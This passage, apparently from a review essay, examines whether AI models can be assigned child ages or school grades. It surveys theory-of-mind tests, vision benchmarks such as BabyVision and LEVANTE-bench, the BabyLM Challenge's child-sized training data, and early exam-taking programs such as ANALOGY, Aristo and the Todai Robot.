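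Kosinski also suggests that a model may fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency, just as poor children once failed an IQ question because they didn't know the word "regatta". Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen found some support for this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024). By changing the story in small steps, they showed that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. This matters for deciding whether a model can track beliefs, but it doesn't justify the age label. Seven-year-olds know that they can see through clear plastic, so anyone who relied on the label would expect the model to know it too.

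Shapira and colleagues also suspected shortcuts. They named their study *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) cites their study and Ullman's paper as evidence that success on these tests doesn't generalise well beyond a few standard situations.

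Ullman expected later models to pass the altered stories, but argues that even then the tests could be valid for children and not for machines. A language model has read vastly more text than any child has heard, and it may reach the same answers by a different process. This argument also has a practical version. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that decades of research have shown that people who do well on theory-of-mind tests tend to have other social and cognitive abilities. In 2023, researchers had hardly begun to look for such a connection in language models.

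### The same tests for children and models

Van Duijn and colleagues gave the same tests to 11 models and 73 Dutch and international schoolchildren aged seven to ten. Most of the models did worse than the children, but GPT-4 did better overall. The younger children averaged 0.45 out of 1 on the simplest false-belief test, which is surprisingly low because most children their age should pass it. They had to read the stories on a screen, type their answers and explain them, and the explanation was worth two of the three points. The comparison with the models therefore also tested reading and typing.

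The format affected models' scores too. GPT-3.5's davinci-003 version did very well when Kosinski asked it to complete sentences, but scored very low when van Duijn and colleagues asked it open questions.

The researchers also wrote entirely new stories that tested the same principles. On those about second-order beliefs (what one character thinks another believes), even GPT-4 scored well below the children, whose own average was only 0.225. On a test of lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffs, the children's scores fell steeply as the situations became more complicated, while the models' fell much less. Several models did worse than the children on the easier situations and better on the hardest, so no single age describes their performance.

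*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 adults. GPT-4 performed at or above human level on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but was weak at spotting a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could make the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it. Meta's LLaMA2 beat people only on the faux pas test, apparently because it tended to assume that characters don't know things.

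### Models of 2025

Newer models score near the maximum on the tests from 2023. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini. GPT-5 made only one partial mistake.

Because the models might have read Ullman's stories in training, the researchers wrote new ones that used seven of his kinds of change. The models handled five kinds well, with occasional lapses. They nearly always failed the other two, in which someone moves an object between transparent containers, or from the top of one container to the top of another. Only GPT-5 got any credit on these, with half marks for the transparent containers. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look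 on the chest, although he would see the flower when he walked in.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require the reader to picture the scene. Failure to understand transparency can't be the whole explanation, since Claude passed the transparent version of the mislabelled-container story. But each model answered only four questions of these two kinds, and the study has no human results on them, so it's possible that some people would make the same mistake.

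Other recent studies have asked models to use theory of mind and compared them with adults. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to create beliefs in simulated characters by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, but its results varied more than theirs when the same problem moved to a different setting, such as from a hotel to a hospital. The 40 human participants were recruited online, had to pass two simple versions of the task before taking part, and used a click-and-drag display rather than text.

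In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and adults play repeated games against a computer opponent that adapted to their choices. GPT-5 did about as well as the adults in a game between an employee who may shirk and an employer who may inspect, and better than them in rock-paper-scissors. An older model, GPT-4.1, averaged 18.5 points per round in the employee game, far less than the adults. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before each move, it averaged 27.8, and the difference from the adults was no longer significant.

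## Vision models compared with children aged three to twelve

Picture tests suit young children because they can answer by pointing before they learn to read. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text, can now take many of the same tests. The largest comparison with children, published in June 2026, found that the tasks that are hard for the models partly overlap with those that are hard for children, whereas early results had seemed to show the models failing at things toddlers find easy.

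### Concepts arranged by Piaget's stages

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, looked for Moravec's pattern in core knowledge, the basic understanding of objects, space and other people that humans show very early in life. They assigned 12 concepts to Piaget's stages. Object permanence, the knowledge that hidden things still exist, belongs to the first stage, which ends at about age two. Seeing a scene from another person's position belongs to a middle stage that starts at about seven. Understanding intentions and using tools belong to the last, which starts at 11 or 12. The researchers wrote 1,503 questions about pictures and videos and tested 230 models on them, using 11 different prompts.

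The models did significantly better on concepts from the last developmental stage than on earlier ones. As model size increased, performance improved significantly less on seven of the nine earlier concepts than on the last-stage ones, and perspective-taking got worse. Versions that reason at length before answering did no better on most concepts.

Some right answers also came from shortcuts. Li and colleagues altered 45 of the pictures so that the correct answer flipped, much as Ullman had altered false-belief stories. One original showed a bridge that only seems to narrow as it recedes, and in the altered picture the bridge actually narrows. GPT-4o still said that the converging lines create an illusion.

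The scores for single concepts look less like a reversal:

| Concept | Stage | People | GPT-4o | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where one object ends and another begins | First | 86% | 87% | 81% |
| Object permanence | First | 88% | 53% | 74% |
| Perspective-taking | Middle | 92% | 43% | 74% |
| Understanding intentions | Last | 82% | 85% | 35% |
| Tool use | Last | 92% | 97% | 92% |

GPT-4o scored higher than people on one first-stage concept, and it averaged 71% on the first stage and 57% on the middle stage, its lowest. InternVL3-78B, an open model, was good at perspective-taking and very poor at intentions, the opposite of GPT-4o. Across all 12 concepts, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's is about 0.12. This figure is rough because some concepts are easier to guess right than others, but it suggests that GPT-4o's order of difficulty is mostly unrelated to the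 human one.

The study also can't show how any of these models compare with a child, because no children took part. Its human answers came from 20 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Li and colleagues made the questions harder than those psychologists give to children, because they considered the models' knowledge comparable to that of well-educated adults. The workers got only 76% right on spatial understanding, a first-stage concept. Piaget's stages mark when children first grasp an idea in some simple form, not when they could answer these questions about it, so a model that fails the questions isn't necessarily behind a two-year-old.

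### Puzzles that children find easy

For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested children as well as adults and AI models. The benchmark, released in January 2026, has 388 picture puzzles of 22 types, such as following one line through a tangle, finding the odd one out, or counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. The puzzle types come from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%.

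The comparison with children is based on much less evidence. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to 20 children at each of the ages three, six, ten and twelve, all from one school, and gave them one 45-minute class period. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

On a 20-question test, a gap of 20 percentage points is four questions. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get from 6 to 14 right about 96% of the time, so a different choice of 20 puzzles might have widened or closed the gap. Chen and colleagues also warn that results may differ in other schools and cultures. The pilot is good evidence that young children can solve many puzzles that the models failed, but a norm group of 20 children per age is too small to support an age equivalent.

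*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with an even smaller group: three children aged six and seven. The models were given 500 multiple-choice questions in ten tasks, including reading clocks, assembling jigsaws and tracing paths. The children averaged 95.3 out of 100, and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 67.3. The children's scores show that some children of that age can answer most of the questions, but they are very weak evidence of how a typical child would do.

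On *KidVis*, GPT-5's scores ranged from 48 on visual tracking to 82 on visual memory, while children scored between 94 and 96 on all six abilities. Because the children found everything easy, their scores give no order of difficulty to compare with the model's. Most of *BabyVision* has the same limitation for adults. Both benchmarks can reveal a gap between people and models, but they are poor tests of whether the tasks that are harder for people are easier for models.

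Wang and colleagues also report a "scaling law paradox". In the Qwen3-VL family, the average score rose from 34.3 to 38.6 as the models grew from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), then fell to 36.3 at 30 billion. A drop of 2.3 points on 500 questions could easily be chance. Size seems to help a little on *BabyVision*, where models from the same family improved from 14.6% at 4 billion parameters to 22.2% at 235 billion, with a small dip on the way.

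### The same six tasks for 1,547 children

The best evidence on order comes from *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), which used results from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12: 1,020 in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. The tasks came from LEVANTE, an international project that measures how children learn and differ. Psychologists had already checked the tasks' reliability and validity for children.

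| Task | What the child or model does | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Matches a word to one of four pictures | Relatively well |
| Sentence understanding | Matches a sentence to one of four pictures | Relatively well |
| Mathematics | Identifies numbers, compares them, calculates | Relatively well |
| Theory of mind | Answers questions about characters' beliefs and feelings | About equally well on types of question that children find unequally hard |
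| Matrix reasoning | Picks the missing image in a three-by-three pattern | Poorly |
| Mental rotation | Tells a rotated shape from its mirror image | Near chance |

The children's tests were adaptive, so each child saw only questions suited to their ability. Tan and colleagues used the Rasch model, or a close variant of it, to estimate how each child would have done on the rest. They gave 22 models every question at least ten times, with the answer options shuffled. The smallest model had 256 million parameters, and the set included the commercial models GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

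Tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for models too, and this pattern was stronger in more capable models. Even the best models matched the children less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. Tan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to vocabulary, where the models did very well, and mental rotation, where they did very badly. With only six tasks, one or two unusual results can change the correlation a lot.

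Part of the trend with capability is also automatic. Mental rotation questions have two options and vocabulary questions have four, so a model that always guesses will get half of the first and a quarter of the second right. It will look better at mental rotation even though it can do neither task, so a model's order of difficulty means little until the model is good at something.

Within a task, the order of question difficulty was only slightly similar for models and children. Children were relatively good at addition and much worse at multiplication and fractions, while the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. Children found it easier to rotate flat shapes than solid ones, but the models did slightly better with solid ones, although the difference may mean little because all the scores were near chance. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on the mathematics questions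 in this analysis, so they had no order of difficulty to compare.

An age label depends most on models and children missing the same questions. But knowing which questions an eight-year-old usually misses only slightly improves a guess about which ones a model will miss.

**Agreement by error.** Two test-takers can get the same question wrong in different ways, so Tan and colleagues also compared the answers themselves. For each question, they calculated the shares of children and of the model's runs that chose each option. They compared these using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model's shares predict the children's choices. It is zero when the shares are identical, and it grows when children often choose an option that the model rarely or never chooses. They calculated it separately for groups of children with similar ability, because more able children had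 seen harder questions.

In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the larger models answered most like more able children, while the smallest models answered most like less able children, who were often younger. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, how closely the models' answers matched the children's depended more on which model was tested than on the children's ability.

It is tempting to conclude that a small model makes a young child's mistakes, but the measure can produce this result when a model is only guessing. Suppose 60% of a group of children choose the right picture, 30% choose a tempting wrong one, 10% choose another and nobody chooses the fourth:

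| Model's behaviour | Divergence from the children |
|---|---|
| Chooses the four pictures 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of the time | 0.1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 |
| Always chooses the right picture | 10.2 |

The model that is always right gets a very large divergence because it never makes the children's mistakes, and the divergence would be infinite if Tan and colleagues had not added a tiny number to every share. The random guesser gets a far lower divergence, which makes it look more childlike, although it has none of the children's misconceptions. The divergence was also low for mental rotation, where the models were close to guessing. A stricter test would compare only the wrong answers, to see whether the model chooses the same wrong picture that tempts the children.

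The wording of the prompt also affects scores. The smallest Qwen model's vocabulary score ranged from 48% to 84% across prompts. No prompt reliably raised the models tested on mental rotation above chance. Three models with extra training in spatial reasoning did no better. Their initial score of 59% was one a model could get by favouring one answer position. Tan and colleagues don't assign any model an age or a grade, although they subtitled *LEVANTE-bench* with a question about whether a model is smarter than a fifth-grader.

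### How much depends on the choice of tasks

The way these studies chose their tasks explains much of the conflict between them. Chen and colleagues had noticed that models fail at puzzles young children can solve, so they set out to collect such puzzles. Wang and colleagues had a similar aim. Narayanan objected to this kind of selection in discussions of Moravec's paradox.

A new choice of tasks can still produce a large gap between models and humans. A few months after *BabyVision*, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduced 17 other kinds of visual task, such as counting the separate regions in an image. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. These results are from July 2026, when the same models were very strong at reasoning and programming.

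LEVANTE's tasks come from a battery that psychologists designed to measure differences among children, not to expose models' weaknesses. But Tan and colleagues may have favoured the models by choosing six tasks that suit vision-language models and have multiple-choice answers, and by dropping the questions that ask children to place a number on a line. If they had kept only mental rotation and matrix reasoning, their results would look much like those in *BabyVision*, whereas with only vocabulary and mathematics, the models would appear to perform as well as good pupils.

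Models and children agreed only slightly on individual questions even within tasks, including tasks the models did well on overall, so the selection of tasks can't fully explain the differences between them. A tester who chose a fairer mix of tasks might still be unable to predict a model's mistakes from a child's.

### Image size, drawing and practice

A model may fail a picture puzzle because it did not receive the picture properly. Vision-language models cut an image into patches and convert them into a limited number of "visual tokens", lists of numbers that the language part can process. Wang and colleagues suspect that this breaks up thin lines, which would explain why models make mistakes when tracing a path. Chen and colleagues suspect that models convert images into something like words, and so lose shapes that are hard to describe.

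Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ResVision*, tested how much the presentation of the image matters. Their program measures how much fine detail a picture contains and resizes it accordingly before the model sees it. A second component lets the model request enlarged close-ups and shows each one next to the whole picture. Neither adds any information or retrains the model. In November 2026 they reported these scores on *BabyVision*:

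| Model | Original images | Resized images | Resized, with close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 55.1% | 74.1% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2% | 70.9% | 77.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5% | 60.1% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 48.5% | 59.4% |

January's best score of 49.7% is therefore well out of date. For Kimi-K3, resizing alone closed about half of the gap to the adults' 94.1%, and adding close-ups brought that to about two thirds. The setting that controls how long the model reasons also made a large difference. With resizing and close-ups, Kimi-K3 scored 58.1% at low effort and 80.8% at maximum. Any "visual age" assigned to Kimi-K3 in its original configuration would have needed revising, even though the model itself had not changed.

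Vision models can also fail to use visual information they have received. Zhan and colleagues showed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next rows of objects and asked how many there were. The model was right at least 93% of the time when there was less than one object per visual token, 27% of the time when there was exactly one, and never when there was more than one. Yet a simple classifier trained on the same visual tokens gave the correct count every time, so the information had reached the language part of the model.

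Another objection is that people solve mazes by drawing, so a written answer may understate what a model can see. Chen and colleagues made a second benchmark, BabyVision-Gen, in which image generators mark the solution on the picture. The best of the three tested, Google's NanoBanana-Pro, solved 18.3% of the 280 puzzles, and none of the three solved a maze. These results give the objection little support, but they don't refute it, because the generators are not the models that answered in words.

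Training on similar puzzles might also close the gap. Chen and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,400 practice examples and rewarded it for correct answers. Its *BabyVision* score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score for completing flat patterns rose from 23.3% to 45.0%, but its average on visual tracking fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers think practice helps most where a model can reason in words, and following a line is hard to put into words. The experiment used one small model and about three days of training, so it doesn't show what a large developer could achieve.

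The *BabyVision* puzzles have been public since January, and the team behind them included researchers from Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which make Kimi and Qwen. Some developers may already have trained newer models on similar puzzles, which would make those models' scores harder to compare with those of children who saw the puzzles for the first time in class. No child took the full set of 388, so Kimi-K3's score of 80.8% has no age equivalent.

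## Training language models on as much language as a child hears

Researchers have also used children as a guide to how much language to train a model on. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, can train their models on up to about as many words as a child has heard by the age of twelve. The best entries have come close to adults on a test of English grammar, but they don't have a twelve-year-old's command of language, and they seem to learn words in a different order from children.

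### Counting a child's words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), the report on the 2023 round, estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. The estimate goes back to recordings from 329 English-speaking families around Denver. Children between two months and four years old wore a small recorder all day, and software estimated how many words adults spoke near them, including words meant for someone else. The average was about 12,700 words in a 12-hour day, or 4.6 million a year. The standard deviation across families was about 4,300 words a day, so if family averages follow a bell curve, the range from 2 to 7 million covers about nine families in ten.

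Twelve years at those rates gives 24 to 84 million words, which Warstadt and colleagues round up to 100 million. An average child would have heard about 56 million, so the limit is generous. The limit is also partly guesswork, because the recordings stop at age four and leave out other children, television and anything the child reads.

Other estimates vary more widely. The home studies listed in *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* averaged between 972 and 2,729 adult words an hour, or 4 to 12 million a year assuming 12-hour days. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, suggests a lower bound of 100,000 words a month and a soft upper bound of a million, which would total 14 to 144 million words by age twelve.

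This uncertainty is small compared with the amount of text used to train large models. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so that is about 11 trillion words, or roughly 110,000 times the BabyLM limit. An average child would need over two million years to hear as much. Frank put the gap between children and the models of 2023 at four or five orders of magnitude.

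### The rules and the tests

Teams can train on up to 100 million words, or enter a smaller track with a limit of 10 million. Warstadt and colleagues equate the smaller limit with the language a child hears in the first two to five years of life. The organisers supply a collection of text, and since 2024 teams may also bring their own. In the first year, 31% of the supplied text was film subtitles and only 5% was transcribed speech to children, because the organisers had fewer than 10 million words of it. In 2024, after they had found more, transcripts of adults talking with children, including the children's own words, made up 29% of the text.

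The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The boys near the car are waiting" and "The boys near the car is waiting". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so it doesn't need to understand any instructions.

The comprehension tests come from the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections and include deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers' own small models did no better than chance on these tests without further training. Teams therefore train each model on labelled examples of the task, which don't count towards the word limit.

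### Four rounds of results

ELC-BERT, by Charpentier and Samuel, won both text-only tracks in 2023. Like Google's older BERT, it learns by filling in missing words from the context on both sides, but each of its layers receives a weighted mix of the outputs of all the earlier layers. Warstadt and colleagues compared the 100-million-word version with Meta's Llama 2:

| | ELC-BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
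| Training text | Under 100 million words | 2 trillion tokens |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 85% | 84% |
| Comprehension (GLUE) | 78% | 84% |
| Preference for grammatical rules (MSGS) | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Overall score | 0.74 | 0.71 |

ELC-BERT's overall lead came from MSGS, a test in which a model learns to sort sentences from examples that fit two rules equally well, such as "contains an adjective" and "contains the word *the*". The way it sorts new sentences then shows which rule it learned. MSGS made up a fifth of the total score, so ELC-BERT's advantage there contributed about 0.04, more than the whole gap between it and Llama 2. On grammar the two models scored almost the same, which is still remarkable given how much more text Llama 2 was trained on.

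However, ELC-BERT had gone through its text more than 450 times, for a total of about 44 billion words. An average child would need over 9,000 years to hear that many. The version in the 10-million-word track made more than 2,000 passes.

GPT-BERT, which learns both to fill in missing words and to predict the next one, won both tracks in 2024. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, report that it scored 86.1% on BLiMP, 2.5 points below people. It did much worse on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge about things like physical properties and social situations, scoring 58.4% where guessing gives 50%. Most other entries scored close to chance on EWoK. Hu and colleagues also found that entries using more computation tended to score higher.

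The organisers then limited repeated reading. Since 2025, a model on the leaderboard may process at most 1 billion words in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one, usually ten passes through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports no strong link between computation and scores in that year's text-only tracks. In the larger track, the winner on language tasks was a diffusion model, which generates text by filling in masked words over several steps. It averaged 58.4, but the organisers' version of GPT-BERT, trained under the same limit, reached 63.0. In the smaller track, GPT-BERT scored 57.3, just below the 58.3 of a model that concentrated on the words it found hardest to predict.

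For 2026, the BabyLM organisers added a track for models trained on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Scores on EWoK, a test of world knowledge, remained low. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) came out, the top score in the 100-million-word English track was 59.54%, barely a point above GPT-BERT's score two years earlier.

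Grammar doesn't seem to require a big network either. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a 12-million-parameter model that scored 71.2% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, while the organisers' GPT-2 model, ten times its size, scored 65.2%. There are good results in French too. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a model trained on 100 million words of French scored 86.0% on a similar test of Quebec French.

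### Adding pictures

Children see many of the things they hear about, so the organisers expected pictures to help. They opened a track for models trained on images and text. None of the 2024 entries beat the organisers' own models, and neither did the only competition entry in 2025. Choshen and colleagues closed the track in 2026, though teams may still use images in other tracks.

The fault may lie partly with the competition. Ganescu and colleagues, cited by Charpentier and colleagues, did beat the organisers' models by controlling how much visual information the network used for each word. They suggested that the image data supplied to teams, which another network had already processed, was holding entries back. Another paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* also beat earlier image-trained models, but found that they still did worse than text-only models on language tests.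 Hu and colleagues point out that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, so it's not obvious that pictures should improve grammar.

Pictures matter more for learning what words refer to. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a head camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network to match frames from the video with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. When they gave it a word, such as "ball", and four pictures, it chose the right picture 61.6% of the time across 22 words, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

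The recordings cover only about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period, so simple association seems able to teach some names from very little experience. But the test covered words for things visible in a still image, and the network worked from transcripts, so it didn't have to pick words out of continuous speech. At 25 months, most children can also combine words to make requests, such as asking for the ball.

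Results from one child might not hold for others, so Qin, Wang and Lake (2024), in *A Systematic Investigation of Learnability from Single Child Linguistic Input*, trained six kinds of text-only model on transcripts from each of three children. The models grouped words sensibly and learned some grammar from all three sets.

### Do models learn in the same order as children?

A language model given as much language as a child hears might still learn it in a different order. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language Acquisition: Do Children and Language Models Follow Similar Learning Stages?*, trained 48 GPT-2 models from scratch and tested them repeatedly during training with 96 sets of language questions. They compared the results with the speech of 54 children aged 18 months to six years.

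Like children, the models tended to learn skills in the same order as one another, but only some of their stages matched the children's. The models also learned all the skills in parallel, so even those they mastered last began improving in the first steps of training. Part of the mismatch may arise because the children had to produce sentences, while the models only had to assign probabilities to them.

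*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2022) is the best-known study of how models learn individual words. Chang and Bergen tracked more than 600 words from a checklist that parents use to record what their children can say. Children's age of acquisition for a word is the age at which half of them say it. For models, Chang and Bergen used surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the word where it appears. They counted a word as learned when its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest level.

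That is a much weaker achievement than saying a word. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so random guessing gives a surprisal of about 15 bits, and a word's surprisal eventually falls to 5 bits. The model "acquires" the word at 10 bits, halfway between the two, when it gives the word a probability of about one in a thousand in the places where it occurs.

Chang and Bergen found that word frequency mattered far more for models than for children. Children usually say "ball" long before "the", although they hear "the" far more often. A word's concreteness, length and part of speech also affected models and children very differently. But both were slower to learn words that tend to appear in long sentences.

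Later work has mostly confirmed the mismatch. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, tried several other definitions of knowing a word, including whether the model recognises where the word doesn't belong. None produced a learning order that correlated with the children's.

BabyLM added a test based on Chang and Bergen's method in 2025. One entry in the 10-million-word track, MoEP, did particularly well on it, according to Charpentier and colleagues. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a model that beat the organisers' GPT-2 on most language tests showed no reliable correlation with the order in which children learn words. GPT-2's correlation was −11.58, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, so it tended slightly to learn children's early words late. Some of the disagreement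 may arise because the test measures surprisal on ordinary web pages, where "ball" appears in very different contexts than it does in a nursery.

Teams have also tried to make models learn more like children by giving them easy text first. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams used some version of this approach, and most saw no consistent benefit. It remained the most popular approach in 2024 and 2025 but still did not win.

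### How equal is the input?

A hundred million words of text differs from a hundred million words of speech. Text has spaces between words and a standard spelling for each, while a child has to work out where words begin and end in a continuous stream of sound, often with other people talking. Goriely and colleagues, whose work Hu and colleagues describe, converted the training text into symbols for speech sounds, though these were still far cleaner than a recording of everyday conversation. Models trained on the symbols were better at judging whether made-up words sounded plausible, but models that used standard text processing did better on BabyLM's other tests.

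Frank suggests three reasons why children need so few words to learn language: evolution may have prepared their brains for it, they experience the world through all their senses, and they learn by talking with people who adapt to them. A word count doesn't account for these advantages or for differences in testing. Psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of support, while developers often give models hard ones.

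Repeated reading favours the models. Under the current limit, a model in the larger track can still process a billion words, which would take an average child more than 200 years to hear. The organisers accept that children may replay experiences in memory, but find hundreds of repetitions implausible.

Synthetic text is harder to account for. Hu and colleagues describe a team that had GPT-4 write stories using the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. The sentences are simple, but GPT-4 had been trained on a vast amount of text. Under the 2026 rules, text generated by a larger model counts towards the 100-million-word limit, but the text that the larger model was trained on doesn't. A team can also pass on the larger model's knowledge through distillation, which trains the smaller model to copy the larger one's probabilities. In that case, the larger model's training text, possibly trillions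 of words, does count.

So far, help from larger models hasn't produced a big advantage. In 2025, the best entry in a track for learning from a "teacher" model used Llama to score the small model's stories for coherence, readability and creativity. It averaged 54.4 on language tasks, compared with 54.1 for the organisers' own attempt and 63.0 for the best GPT-BERT model.

### Why equal input doesn't give a model an age

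An average child has heard 10 million words soon after turning two. The version of GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words in 2024 scored 81.2% on BLiMP, and the version trained on 100 million words scored only about five points higher. Assigning the models ages by word count would therefore imply that almost all of the progress on this test happens by the age of two, and very little over the next ten years. BLiMP has no official scores for children, so a model's score can't be converted directly into an age.

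On other abilities, the same models are far behind children. Frank notes that even a child who has heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Models trained on human-sized amounts of text usually can't learn a new task from instructions or a few examples. Charpentier and colleagues tried to use simple prompts instead of extra training for the comprehension tests, but had to give up. They cite evidence that the mechanism behind this kind of learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. They also report a study by Askari and colleagues, in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by being irrelevant.

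These models fail both conditions for a useful age label: their order of learning only partly matches children's, and their abilities are very uneven.

BabyLM is better evidence about learnability, meaning what a learner could in principle work out from the language it receives. Some linguists have long argued that children hear too little to learn grammar without inborn knowledge of language. GPT-BERT has no built-in rules about subjects or verbs, yet it learned to prefer most of the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 challenge had also learned a wide range of constructions (patterns that pair a form with a meaning), including some hard ones. This suggests that 100 million words of text contain enough information for a fairly general learning method to learn at least these patterns.

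Even if a model learns grammatical patterns from as much language as a child hears, children may not learn them the same way. Children learn from speech and don't get ten passes through it, as models can with text. A model's failures are even harder to interpret. Models trained on BabyLM-sized datasets only partly learn the link between "what" and "bought" in questions like "What did she say he bought?", and often don't extend it to related sentences. Children may have inborn help with such questions, or a better-designed model might learn them from the same text. Hu and colleagues found that 2024 BabyLM entries with built-in linguistic assumptions scored about seven points lower than others, after accounting for the other methods they used, but the teams may have built in the wrong assumptions.

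## School-grade labels: from science exams to benchmark questions

A question's school grade is a poor guide to whether a model will get it right. Schools already sort questions by grade, so it seems natural to describe a program that passes an eighth-grade test as working at an eighth-grade level. Programs have been taking school tests since the 1960s, usually with some parts left out, and the newest models score near the top of many of them.

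### Programs that took school tests

An early program to be given a school-grade label was ANALOGY, which Thomas Evans wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It solved a kind of puzzle common in intelligence tests: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these other figures? Its score fell between the medians for ninth-graders and twelfth-graders. Evans gave it coded descriptions of the lines and curves in each figure, so it didn't have to process images. It could answer no other kind of question and, unlike a ninth-grader with the same score, couldn't read the test's instructions.

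Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered questions from New York State's science exams. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports that it got 91.6% of the eighth-grade questions it took right, or 109 out of 119. The best system in 2016 scored 59.3%. One question asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. The correct answer is "move more rapidly", and the wrong options include "gain mass". Aristo combined eight question-answering programs, but most of its success came from two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which the team had trained further on reading exercises and science questions.

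Clark and colleagues tested Aristo only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Another quarter are multiple-choice questions with diagrams, and the remaining half need a written answer, nearly always about a diagram. Aristo's 91.6% therefore amounts to about 23% of the questions on the full exam. The state also counts laboratory work for roughly 40% of a pupil's result.

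Aristo's scores for different grades are odd too. On exams from 2017 to 2019, it averaged 92.8% on fourth-grade questions and 93.3% on eighth-grade ones. A pupil who gets 93% on eighth-grade science would presumably find the fourth-grade exam very easy. Aristo scored lower on twelfth-grade questions, at just above 83%.

Japan's National Institute of Informatics set a more ambitious goal when it began the Todai Robot project in 2011 ("Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo). NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) says the institute wanted a high score on the national multiple-choice entrance exam by 2016, and later a pass on the university's own exam. In a 2016 mock exam the program got 525 points out of 950, well short of the 80% it needed. DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016) gives its standard score as "57.1%", but a Japanese standard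 score is a position on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, not a percentage. If scores follow a bell curve, 57.1 is better than about three quarters of test-takers. The program had gained 14 points since 2015, but its standard score fell slightly because the students had improved too.

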